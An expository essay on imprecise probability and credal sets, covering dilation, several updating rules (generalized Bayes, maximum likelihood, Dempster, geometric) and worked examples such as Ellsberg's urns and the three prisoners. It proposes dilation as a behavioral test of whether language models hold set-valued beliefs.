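# Dilation and updating rules as behavioral tests of imprecise belief in AI models

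## Sets of probabilities, and what it would mean for a model to hold one

Theories of imprecise probability represent a reasoner's uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. Orthodox Bayesian theory uses a single distribution, which gives each event one number, and updates it by conditioning on new evidence. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and engineers have turned to sets for cases where the evidence seems too thin to support one number. For example, if someone puts the probability that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 at 0.75, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why it should not be 0.75001.

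Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning agents, represents an agent's beliefs with sets of probability distributions. Separately, researchers have started to ask language models for a lower and an upper probability instead of a single confidence score. A model that answers with a range may hold something like a set of distributions, or it may only be producing the kind of text the question calls for. One way to test this from behavior is to give the model evidence that should make a reasoner with a set of distributions less precise, and see whether the model's range widens.

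### Two urns

The standard example comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each color. The other may hold anything from 0 to 100 red balls, and the bettor doesn't know how many. Someone draws a ball at random, and a correct bet on its color wins $100.

The probability of drawing red from the known urn is 0.5, because its balls could be counted. A Bayesian will usually also answer 0.5 for the unknown urn, because nothing favors red over black, but this answer rests on very different evidence. Philosophers distinguish the balance of evidence (which way it leans) from its weight (how much of it there is). The evidence about the two urns has the same balance, but only the evidence about the known urn has any weight.

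The difference affects how people bet. Most of the people Ellsberg questioned did not care which color they bet on within an urn, but they preferred the known urn for either color. Suppose such a person has one probability r for drawing red from the unknown urn and always takes the bet with the higher expected payoff. Preferring the known urn for red means that r is below 0.5, but preferring it for black means that 1 − r is below 0.5 and r is therefore above 0.5, so no single value of r is consistent with both preferences.

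Ellsberg admitted that his evidence was informal, but he reported that many people stuck to these choices after thinking them over. They included L. J. Savage, even though the choices violate his own axioms of rational choice. Later experiments found the pattern in many subjects, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some in which it was rarer than people tend to assume. It also describes a rival explanation that doesn't require sets of probabilities. People may suspect that whoever offers the bet can rig the unknown urn, and a reasoner with that suspicion would avoid the urn even with a single probability distribution.

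A single distribution can represent the difference between the urns in its conditional probabilities. If a reasoner draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back, the probability of red on the next draw stays at 0.5 for the known urn. For the unknown urn, it rises to 0.67 if the reasoner began by treating every mix as equally likely. But the single distribution gives no reason to prefer the known urn before any draw.

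### Credal sets, lower and upper probability

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that together represent one reasoner's uncertainty. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. "Convex" means that it includes every weighted average of its members: a reasoner who takes 0.2 and 0.6 seriously as chances of red must also take 0.4 seriously. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives to it, and the upper probability is the largest. In symbols, for a credal set P and an event A:

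- lower probability of A = min p(A), over all p in P
- upper probability of A = max p(A), over all p in P

For the known urn, the set has one member, so the lower and upper probabilities of red are both 0.5. For the unknown urn, the set contains every possible chance of red, so the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen.

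Lower and upper probabilities do not add up as ordinary probabilities do. González-Bravo and López (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, give the example of a bag of 100 gummies, of which 30 are red and the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportion. Green has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7, and so does yellow. But "green or yellow" has a probability of exactly 0.7, because every distribution in the set assigns it that value.

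An interval therefore summarizes a credal set but omits some of its information. Suppose one coin of unknown bias is tossed twice, or two coins, each of unknown bias, are tossed once each. In both cases, the probability of heads on any single toss has the interval from 0 to 1. But the probability that the two tosses match ranges from 0.5 to 1 with one coin, because any bias makes a match more likely, and from 0 to 1 with two coins. More generally, a credal set always fixes lower and upper bounds, but different sets can share the same bounds, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) notes.

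### Choosing with a set

A credal set alone does not determine which option to choose, because different options can be best under different members of the set. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to choose the option whose lowest expected payoff over the credal set is highest.

Suppose the unknown urn holds between 40 and 70 red balls, and a correct bet wins $10. The credal set then contains every chance of red from 0.40 to 0.70.

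| Bet | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff | Expected payoff if 55 balls are red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either color, known urn | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Red, unknown urn | $4.00 | $7.00 | $5.50 |
| Black, unknown urn | $3.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 |

A reasoner who follows the worst-case rule bets on the known urn, which guarantees an expected payoff of $5. A Bayesian with the same information who spreads belief evenly over the possible mixes calculates a 0.55 chance of drawing red from the unknown urn, and bets on that instead.

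*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) cites a result that derives the worst-case rule from natural axioms on preferences, but there are other rules. Ellsberg thought the pure worst-case rule threw away good information. He proposed a weighted mix of the worst case and a best estimate, with more weight on the estimate the more confident a person is in it. With the numbers above and a best estimate of 0.55, someone who puts a quarter of the weight on the estimate values red from the unknown urn at about $4.38 and stays with the known urn. Someone who puts three quarters of the weight there values it at about $5.13 and switches to the unknown urn. A stricter approach ranks one option above another only when it is better under every distribution in the set, and here it leaves the known urn and red from the unknown urn unranked. A choice therefore always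 tests a credal set together with some rule for acting on it.

### Two other sources of a range

A second-order distribution is a single probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown chance. For the original unknown urn, it might put equal weight on each of the 101 possible mixes. This also yields a range, since the middle 90 percent of the weight falls roughly between 5 and 95 red balls. But the reasoner can use the weights to average the possible chances of red, which gives 0.5 again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that if this average guides the bets, the second-order distribution reduces to an ordinary probability and cannot account for the urn choices. Using the weights in some other way could account for them, but would depart from orthodox theory as much as a credal set does.

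*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses "second-order uncertainty" for the imprecision shown by the width of a probability interval. This is easy to confuse with a second-order distribution, which is precise.

Confidence intervals are a third kind of range. A statistician computes one from data, using a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in a fixed share of cases, often 95 percent. If 100 draws with replacement from the unknown urn give 50 reds, the usual 95 percent interval for the share of red balls is about 0.40 to 0.60. This method assumes there is one true value, which more data would estimate more precisely. A credal set has no stated success rate, and it can describe an urn from which nobody has drawn a ball.

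Confidence sets and credal sets can appear in the same work. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly picks among options. It describes a confidence set as one chosen to be narrow and yet contain the true parameter with high probability. The thesis uses a credal set to represent the distributions from which an adversary may choose afresh on every round. More data can reduce the learner's uncertainty about which distributions the credal set contains without necessarily shrinking the set.

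A language model that answers "between 0.4 and 0.6" could be imitating any of these three, and the answer would look the same.

### Three senses of "set-valued belief"

In the sense that is easiest to check, a model has set-valued beliefs if it states two different numbers when asked for its lower and upper probability. That pair of numbers is the elicited interval. Yang and colleagues ask the model for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible for each candidate answer to a question. They repeat the request until the lower probabilities sum to no more than 1. Intervals are easy to get this way, because the prompt requires two numbers and the repetition filters out some responses that would fit no credal set over the competing answers.

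Holding a set of probabilities could instead mean choosing as a set-valued reasoner would, for instance by preferring the known urn for bets on either color. This is a stronger property than reporting an interval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a belief from how others elicit it and from the believer's own access to it. A reasoner with one exact probability might report a range because it has poor access to the number. Its choices would still fit some single distribution in the range, as the entry notes with credit to the philosopher Steele. No single distribution fits the two-urn choices, so they are evidence against this kind of blurred reporting, while a reported interval is not.

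In the most demanding sense, a model holds a set of probabilities if it encodes a set of distributions somewhere in its computation and uses that set. Engineers can build this in. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system in which several small trained add-ons to one frozen model each supply a distribution, and the resulting set bounds the probability of every candidate answer. The system commits to an answer only when no distribution in the set could favor another. An ordinary language model has no part designed for this purpose, so whether it holds a set in this sense depends on whether training has produced such a part inside it anyway.

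A behavioral test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. It measures stated intervals directly, and choices too if it includes bets. It can support a claim about internal encoding only by inference, when rival explanations account for the same behavior less well. How much this matters depends on what one takes belief to be. If beliefs are just dispositions to act, choices would settle whether a model holds a set of probabilities, but they would only be evidence if belief is a real internal quantity. The second view seems safer for language models, because a model can learn from human text how a cautious bettor talks and chooses.

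### Why ask this of language models

Infra-Bayesian theory starts from a weakness in Bayesian learning. Proofs that a learner will eventually do well often assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the learner's initial hypotheses. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that this cannot hold for an agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and can contain more complex agents. Kosoy and Pathak give the example of a game in which Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. The strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, so if Alice plays that strategy, Bob's assumption is false.

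The remedy is to allow incomplete hypotheses. In one of Diffractor and Vanessa's examples, an agent facing a stream of bits knows only that every other bit is 0. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions over streams that satisfy this condition, which leaves the remaining bits unconstrained. The agent then picks its policy by the worst-case rule, as if an opponent, called "Murphy", chose the least favorable member of the set. Plain credal sets turned out not to be enough for consistent updating, so the full theory pairs each distribution with an extra number, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) calls an offset term.

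Developers train language models to output one probability distribution over the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. When a model states an interval, the interval is also a string of tokens drawn from such distributions. A single distribution is therefore the natural first guess about a model's beliefs, but the guess may be wrong, because one distribution over text can reproduce whatever a reasoner that holds a set of distributions would write. If capable models behave like such reasoners, infra-Bayesian results might describe systems that already exist; otherwise, the theory is about agents that somebody would have to build on purpose.

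The proposed test is for dilation, in which a set-valued reasoner's probability interval widens whichever possible observation is made. An experimenter asks a model for its lower and upper probability of an event, supplies evidence that should cause dilation, and then asks for both probabilities again. If the reported interval widens for every possible observation, that is evidence for set-valued belief, to the extent that a simpler process would not also have widened it.

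## How an interval can widen whatever is observed

A reasoner with a single distribution responds to an observation B by Bayes' rule: the new probability of an event A is the probability that A and B both happen, divided by the probability of B. The generalized Bayes rule extends this to a credal set. The reasoner conditions every distribution in the set and keeps all the results. For a credal set P, the new bounds on A are:

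- lower probability of A given B = min p(A and B) / p(B), over all p in P
- upper probability of A given B = max p(A and B) / p(B), over all p in P

Conditioning on an observation B means dividing by p(B), so p(B) must be above 0. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, note that one can require this of every probability function in the set. In an example where some functions give the observation probability 0, they drop those functions and condition the rest.

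Dilation is something this rule can do to an interval. Take a partition, meaning a list of possible observations of which exactly one will occur. The partition dilates A if, for every observation B on the list,

lower(A given B) < lower(A) ≤ upper(A) < upper(A given B).

The old interval then lies strictly inside the new one, whichever observation the reasoner makes. (Some authors use a weaker definition, which lets one end of the interval stay where it was.)

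This can't happen to a single distribution. Its probability for A before the observation is a weighted average of its probabilities for A after each possible observation, so if one observation would raise the probability, another must lower it. The same is true of every member of a credal set. But one observation can raise the probability of A under some members and lower it under others, so both ends of the interval can move outward.

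### A fair coin and an uncertain event

Let X be the toss of a fair coin, and let Y be an event such as rain tomorrow in a distant town. The reasoner knows that Y is independent of the toss and that its probability p is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. A truthful witness then reports whether the two "agree", meaning that the coin landed heads and Y happened, or that it landed tails and Y didn't.

Independence fixes the probability of each combination:

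| | Y happens | Y doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | p/2 (agree) | (1 − p)/2 (disagree) |
| Tails | p/2 (disagree) | (1 − p)/2 (agree) |

The probability of agreement is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is. The probability of heads given agreement is p/2 divided by 1/2, which is p. Given disagreement, it is (1 − p)/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1 − p. As p goes from 0.1 to 0.9, 1 − p goes from 0.9 to 0.1. So the reasoner starts with a probability of exactly 0.5 for heads and ends with the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, whether the witness reports agreement or disagreement.

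Once the reasoner hears "agree", it knows that the coin landed heads if and only if Y happened. Heads and Y must now have the same probability, although only heads had a precise one before the report. Y's probability given either report is still p, so Y keeps its interval and heads takes on the same one.

The report also gives no evidence about p, since agreement is equally likely whatever the value of p. A reasoner whose second-order distribution treats all values from 0.1 to 0.9 as equally likely therefore keeps the same weights, averages over the values and still assigns heads a probability of 0.5. For the same reason, maximum-likelihood updating, which the next section explains, discards no values of p here.

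### Why the wording matters

Suppose the reasoner does not know whether the coin and Y are independent. The credal set then contains every joint distribution in which the coin is fair and Y has a probability from 0.1 to 0.9. One member gives 0 to heads with Y, 0.5 to heads without Y, 0.3 to tails with Y and 0.2 to tails without Y, so agreement guarantees tails. Another gives 0.2 to heads with Y, 0.3 to heads without Y, 0.5 to tails with Y and 0 to tails without Y, so agreement guarantees heads. The interval for heads given agreement is therefore 0 to 1, and similar distributions produce the same interval for heads given disagreement.

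Gong and Meng discuss a well-known version of this from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's greatest boxer is about to fight the greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win, so the boxer's chance of winning ranges from 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the probability of heads goes from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Because the boxer's chance already covers that range, the result is the same whether or not the reasoner assumes that the coin and the fight are independent. A test of whether the reasoner assumes independence needs a narrower range for the boxer's chance, such as 0.1 to 0.9.

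Small changes in what the reasoner knows about Y change the right answer a good deal:

| What the reasoner knows about Y | Heads before | Heads after "agree" | Heads after "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from 0.1 to 0.9, independent of the coin | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Probability from 0.1 to 0.9, relation to the coin unknown | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Probability from 0.6 to 0.9, independent of the coin | 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
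| Probability exactly 0.5, relation to the coin unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the interval widens after either report, but this isn't dilation, because neither new interval contains 0.5. In the last row, nothing changes. When both events have probability 0.5, "both happen" and "neither happens" must be equally likely, however the events depend on each other, so agreement doesn't favor heads or tails.

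A different observation would cause dilation even in that last case. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* describes two coin tosses, each with probability 0.5 of heads, where the second may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability that both land heads can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the reasoner learns that the second toss landed heads, that range is divided by 0.5, so the probability of heads on the first widens from exactly 0.5 to anything from 0 to 1. Learning that the second landed tails has the same effect.

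So leaving out the word "independent" changes the correct answer from "0.1 to 0.9" to "0 to 1". Many readers will assume independence anyway, since coins don't usually influence the weather. Two models that give these different answers may therefore be applying the same rule to different readings of the question. The description of the witness also matters, because, as Pedersen and Wheeler point out, an announcement of "agree" or "disagree" that is random and unrelated to what happened should change nothing.

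Gong and Meng also analyze a famous puzzle with the same problem. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be paroled, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. The textbook answer is that A's chance of parole stays at 1/3, but this assumes that a guard who could name either B or C picks between them at random. If d is the probability that the guard names B when A will be paroled, A's chance is d/(1 + d). The puzzle doesn't specify d, so A's chance dilates from 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2, whichever prisoner the guard names.

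### When dilation occurs

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, worked out the first general conditions for dilation, and Pedersen and Wheeler restate the main theorems with short proofs. The theorems use the dependence between A and B under each distribution. The dependence is positive if observing B makes A more likely, negative if it makes A less likely, and absent if p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B).

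Two of the theorems give necessary conditions for a partition to dilate A. First, for every observation B, A and B must be negatively dependent under the members that give A its lowest probability after B, and positively dependent under those that give A its highest. This follows almost directly from the definition of dilation, since a member whose new probability for A is below the old lower bound must have started with a higher one. Second, a closed and convex set must contain, for every B, a member under which A and B are independent, because a mixture that shifts gradually from a negatively dependent distribution to a positively dependent one must pass through independence.

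Another theorem guarantees dilation if, for every B, some member that gives A its lowest prior probability has negative dependence between A and B, and some member that gives A its highest prior probability has positive dependence. Observing B then lowers the probability of A under the first member and raises it under the second, so the interval widens at both ends. The coin example meets this condition. Every member gives heads a prior probability of 0.5, so every member is at both the bottom and the top of the interval. Agreement makes heads less likely if p is 0.1 and more likely if p is 0.9, and disagreement does the reverse.

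So if A and B are independent under every member of the set, B cannot dilate A. In the coin example, the toss and Y are independent by stipulation, but the reasoner observes whether they agree, and heads is independent of agreement only if p is exactly 0.5. Dilation does not occur in the third row of the table above because no member has p = 0.5, so the direction of the dependence is known.

*The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives a condition for dilation in a set made of two distributions and their mixtures, where the two are equally far from independence in opposite directions. Dilation occurs if the uncertainty about the dependence is large relative to the existing uncertainty about A's probability. An event with a known chance is therefore the easiest kind to dilate, because its probability has no existing uncertainty.

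Dilation doesn't require a precise starting point, and it can be small. Suppose a reasoner puts 90 percent of the weight on one distribution, under which A and B are independent and each has probability 0.5, and lets the other 10 percent go to any distribution. The interval for A starts at 0.45 to 0.55. Learning either B or not-B widens it to about 0.41 to 0.59. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that a set of this type dilates however small the second share is, as long as A and B are independent under the first distribution.

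Their most useful result for a test is that if a reasoner is imprecise about any event, with bounds strictly between 0 and 1, adding independent coin flips is enough to create some event that one of the flips dilates. For example, a probability of 0.6 to 0.9 for Y doesn't cause dilation in the original set-up. Now let Z be a second independent event with probability 2/3, so that the probability of Y and Z both happening is 0.4 to 0.6. Learning whether "the fair coin landed heads" and "Y and Z both happen" are either both true or both false dilates the probability of heads from 0.5 to that same interval. An experimenter can therefore construct a dilation question from almost any topic on which a model gives a range.

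Some credal sets do not dilate until someone adds the coins. Whether a set dilates depends on its shape and not its size, at least for the sets of distributions around a uniform one that Wasserman and Seidenfeld study. They also find that ordinary statistical data tends to reduce dilation. If some possible result would favor every parameter value inside a range over every value outside it, the data cannot dilate the probability of that range. Dilation occurs only with particular kinds of evidence, so a reasoner who became vaguer after all evidence would not be following the generalized Bayes rule.

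### A claimed characterization that fails

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's theorems leave a gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for dilation, which Pedersen and Wheeler claimed to close. By their account, a partition dilates A exactly when every observation B in it meets two conditions. A and B must be negatively dependent under every probability function in the set that comes close to giving A its lowest probability after B, and positively dependent under every one that comes close to giving A its highest probability after B.

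Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that the claim is only half right. Dilation does imply the condition, but the condition doesn't imply dilation. Their counterexample uses two distributions and all the mixtures of them, with two possible observations:

| | Probability of A before | After the first observation | After the second observation |
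|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 0.625 | 0.273 | 0.923 |
| Second distribution | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.056 |
| Interval for the whole set | 0.250 to 0.625 | 0.273 to 0.833 | 0.056 to 0.923 |

The two distributions move in opposite directions after each observation, as Pedersen and Wheeler's condition requires. But after the first observation, the lower bound rises from 0.250 to 0.273, so the new interval doesn't contain the old one. The proof mistakenly assumes that if a distribution's probability for A is close to the new bound before the observation, it must also be close to that bound afterward. This mistake doesn't affect Seidenfeld and Wasserman's own theorems.

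In this example, the interval widens after either observation, from a width of 0.375 to 0.56 or 0.87, but there is no dilation. An experimenter who records only widths would mistake this for dilation, so the two endpoints have to be compared separately.

### Members moving apart

Stewart and Nielsen show in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that dilation is different from distention, their term for the members of a credal set moving further apart. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any single event. A partition distends a set if the greatest distance between its members grows whichever observation the reasoner makes.

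The coin example dilates without distending, because the witness's report doesn't move the members further apart overall. Before the report, the members with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 differ by at most 0.8 about any event, and they differ by that much about Y. Afterward, they still differ by at most 0.8, but they now differ by that much about heads as well.

A set of distributions can also distend without dilating. Stewart and Nielsen give two distributions over four outcomes that start 0.1 apart and end up about 0.17 apart after one observation and 0.107 apart after the other, yet no partition of the four outcomes dilates any event. Other sets do both at once.

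This supports a reading of dilation that the statistician Constantinos Goutis offered in a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper. On this reading, the reasoner was always uncertain about how A and the observation are related. The probability of A alone doesn't show that uncertainty, and the observation reveals it rather than creating it.

### Is dilation a defect?

Many people still find dilation hard to accept. It conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never makes a Bayesian's decisions worse in expectation, and a reasoner who dilates may pay to avoid learning a free fact. Wasserman and Seidenfeld's joint paper records that Wasserman, but not Seidenfeld, found the consequences of dilation unacceptable.

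In 2010, the philosopher Roger White turned this discomfort into an argument against credal sets. In Pedersen and Wheeler's account, a reasoner learns that a fair coin landed the same way up as a "mystery coin" of unknown bias. Since the reasoner knows nothing about the mystery coin, they seem to learn nothing about the fair one from the match, so the probability of heads should stay at 0.5. But the probability of heads given a match equals the mystery coin's bias. If that probability is 0.5 under every member of the set, so is the bias, and the reasoner was never imprecise about the mystery coin. White concluded that credal sets are the wrong way to represent belief. If he is right, a sensible reasoner has a single distribution and doesn't dilate, and an AI model that widens its interval has made a mistake.

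The philosopher James Joyce replied in 2011 that White's premise conflates two ways a report can be uninformative. The report can be independent of the coin, or it can interact with the coin in a way the reasoner doesn't know. The match is uninformative only in the second way. Unless the mystery coin is fair, the match is evidence about the fair coin, possibly strong evidence, but the reasoner doesn't know whether it favors heads or tails. Joyce and Seidenfeld both think that a sensible reasoner with a credal set will therefore widen its interval in the coin example, and that one that stays at 0.5 is claiming to know something it doesn't.

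Joyce seems to have the stronger argument, though it probably won't persuade anyone who already agrees with White. Someone who averages over the possible biases is consistent in assigning 0.5 to both coins before and after the report, but the report gives someone who had refused to average no reason to start. The underlying disagreement is about whether ignorance of a chance justifies treating its possible values as equally likely, and dilation follows from answering no.

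Dilation also looks less strange in a group. Imagine two forecasters who agree that the coin is fair, but one puts the chance of rain at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. If they learn that the coin landed heads if and only if it rained, they will disagree about the coin as much as they did about the rain, and few people would call either forecaster irrational. Stewart and Nielsen similarly argue that dilation is somewhat less troubling in a social setting.

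Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each partly right. With a single distribution, if B is irrelevant to A, then A is irrelevant to B, and the two are independent. With a credal set, observing B can leave the interval for A unchanged even though A and B are dependent under some of the set's distributions, and B can be irrelevant to A while A is relevant to B. They therefore accept Joyce's claim that the match and the fair coin are dependent, but also describe a model in which the match leaves the probability of heads at 0.5. In the same example, learning that the fair coin landed heads still dilates the probability of a match. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation "improper" if it comes from a set that fails to encode what the reasoner knows about how the events are related, and "proper" if the set is built correctly.

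A drawback of Pedersen and Wheeler's model is that it needs one set of joint distributions for the question about heads and another for the question about the match. Without this separation, heads would not stay at 0.5, because under the generalized Bayes rule, any credal set that includes an independent mystery coin with a bias of 0.9 will include a probability of 0.9 for heads after a match. They say they are less interested in defending the model as correct than in showing that it is consistent. In *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, Hibshman and Weninger (2021) try to accommodate the same intuition by adding credal sets about credal sets. This lets them treat independence as a fact about the lower level and "this observation doesn't change my confidence" as a fact about the higher one.

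Pedersen and Wheeler also offer a betting argument. Suppose the reasoner guesses the fair coin's result, winning one euro if right and losing one if wrong, and the bet counts only when the coins match. An opponent who picks a mystery coin biased toward tails can ruin a reasoner who always guesses heads. A reasoner who chooses each guess by flipping another fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the bias, so ignoring the match doesn't reduce the expected payoff. This is true, but it doesn't show that the probability of heads is still 0.5. A reasoner who followed the worst-case rule with an interval widened to [0.1, 0.9] would randomize in the same way, because no other strategy guarantees an expected payoff as high as zero.

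The dispute matters for testing because, if the coin and the uncertain event are independent, a model that keeps heads at 0.5 could have either a single distribution, as White recommends, or a credal set of the kind Pedersen and Wheeler describe. Pedersen and Wheeler's case of two fair tosses with an unknown connection is less ambiguous. They call it a clear and uncontroversial case of dilation, and they agree with Joyce and Seidenfeld that a reasoner with a credal set should widen its interval in this case.

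Even then, the widening might not last. Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish a set of probabilities that stands in for a precise belief nobody has fully measured from a set that is all the reasoner believes. More careful questioning can in principle narrow the first kind until the dilation disappears, but it can't remove the dilation from the second, because there is no more precise belief to find.

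## Updating that discards unlikely distributions

The generalized Bayes rule discards a distribution only if it gave the observation zero probability. Suppose one forecaster put the chance of rain at 1 percent, another put it at 80 percent, and it rained. A reasoner who follows this rule conditions both forecasts on the rain and takes both as seriously as before. Other rules discard members of the credal set that gave the observation a relatively low probability. These rules often give narrower intervals, so a model that doesn't widen its interval may still hold a credal set.

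### Three other rules

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) describes an urn of red, blue and yellow balls. The credal set contains the three distributions below and every mixture of them. Someone draws a ball and truthfully reports that it isn't yellow.

| Distribution | Red | Blue | Yellow | Probability of "not yellow" | Red, given "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
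| Red-heavy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Yellow-heavy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The generalized Bayes rule gives red the interval from 0.25 to 0.75.

Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability, then conditions those. For a credal set P and an observation B:

- distributions kept = every p in P for which p(B) = max q(B), over all q in P
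- lower probability of A given B = min p(A and B) / p(B), over the distributions kept
- upper probability of A given B = max p(A and B) / p(B), over the distributions kept

Only the even distribution survives here, so the probability of red becomes exactly 0.5.

Dempster's rule, which the statistician Arthur Dempster introduced in the 1960s, uses the largest probabilities found anywhere in the set:

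- upper probability of A given B = max p(A and B) / max p(B)
- lower probability of A given B = 1 − max p(not-A and B) / max p(B)

The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977 as an alternative, uses the smallest:

- lower probability of A given B = min p(A and B) / min p(B)
- upper probability of A given B = 1 − min p(not-A and B) / min p(B)

(Some economists, including Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, call this "naive Bayes" updating. It is unrelated to the machine-learning classifier of that name.)

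For the urn, Dempster's formula gives red an interval from 0.5 to 0.67, and the geometric formula gives 0.25 to 0.5. Gong and Meng prove that neither rule's interval can extend beyond the generalized Bayes interval. The same is true of maximum-likelihood updating, because it conditions a subset of the same distributions.

### When maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule agree

Maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule give different answers for Kovach's urn. Dempster's rule gets its upper bound of 0.67 by dividing 0.60 by 0.90, but the 0.60 comes from the red-heavy distribution and the 0.90 from the even one. A distribution with 0.60 red, 0.30 blue and 0.10 yellow would give both numbers. It falls within all of the set's lower and upper probabilities, but it isn't in the set because it isn't a mixture of the three distributions.

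Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, showed that the two rules coincide for a reasoner whom two theories of choice both describe. One theory uses a credal set and the worst-case rule. The other uses a capacity, which gives each event a single number but doesn't require the numbers to add up as probabilities do. For the credal set, this means two conditions. The set must contain every distribution that respects its lower probabilities, and for any two events A and B,

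lower(A or B) + lower(A and B) ≥ lower(A) + lower(B).

Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) explain in *Comment* that, under these conditions, a single member of the set gives both "A and B" and B their highest probabilities. Dempster's ratio then comes from that one distribution, which is one of those that maximum-likelihood updating keeps. Kovach points out that the result does not extend to credal sets in general.

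*Dempster-Shafer Updating and Additivity of the Core* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) gives a short proof that Dempster's rule and maximum-likelihood updating agree for belief functions. These are capacities that can be interpreted as a two-step process. A lottery with known odds picks a group of outcomes, and then an unknown process picks one outcome from that group. A reasoner who learns B and follows Dempster's rule drops every group with no outcome in B and assumes that the unknown process picked an outcome in B from each remaining group. This assumption also makes B as likely as it can be, so maximum-likelihood updating keeps the same distributions.

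### The three prisoners

The three prisoners problem from the previous section fits this description. As before, d is the unknown probability that, when A will go free, the guard names B rather than C as a prisoner who will die.

| Who goes free | Guard names B | Guard names C |
|---|---|---|
| A | d/3 | (1 − d)/3 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 |

The guard names B with probability (1 + d)/3, which gives A the chance of d/(1 + d) found earlier. Gong and Meng compare four answers:

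| Approach | A's chance after "B" | A's chance after "C" |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an indifferent guard (d = 1/2) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| Maximum likelihood, or Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |

The probability of hearing "B" is highest, at 2/3, when d is 1. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only that value, so A's chance becomes 1/2. The probability of hearing "B" is lowest, at 1/3, when d is 0. The geometric rule gives the same chance for A as updating with that value, which is 0.

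The lottery gives a weight of 1/3 to each of three groups of outcomes, one for each prisoner's release. The only unknown is how the guard chooses a name when A will go free. Hearing "B" rules out B's release. Dempster's rule keeps the other two groups at equal weight, so A's probability of release becomes 1/2. The geometric rule keeps only groups whose outcomes all match the observation. Only C's release remains, because the guard could also have said "C" if A were going free.

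Gong and Meng turn this into the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch doors, by letting A swap fates with C. After "B", C's chance is 1/(1 + d), which is never below 1/2, while A's is never above 1/2, so swapping can't lower A's chance. A reasoner who uses generalized Bayes and the worst-case rule raises the guaranteed chance from 0 to 1/2 by swapping. A maximum-likelihood reasoner instead puts both chances at exactly 1/2 and has no reason to pay for the swap.

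### Sure loss

Under maximum-likelihood updating, A's chance rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives. This is an example of sure loss, in which the new interval lies entirely above the old one after every possible observation, or entirely below it after every one.

A maximum-likelihood reasoner can accept two bets that together guarantee a loss. Before the guard speaks, the reasoner will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A dies, since A's chance of dying is 2/3. Afterward, the same reasoner will pay $0.45 for a ticket worth $1 if A goes free, since that chance is now 1/2. The two tickets cost $1.05 and exactly one of them pays $1, so the reasoner loses five cents. A reasoner who uses the geometric rule can lose money by buying the tickets in the opposite order.

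The mistake is that the two answers require incompatible guards. The answer after "B" requires a guard who always names B when there is a choice, and the answer after "C" requires one who always names C. Lin and Payró (2024), in *Updating Under Imprecise Information*, raise the same concern about reasoners who don't know which source produced a signal, since a maximum-likelihood rule can attribute different signals to different sources.

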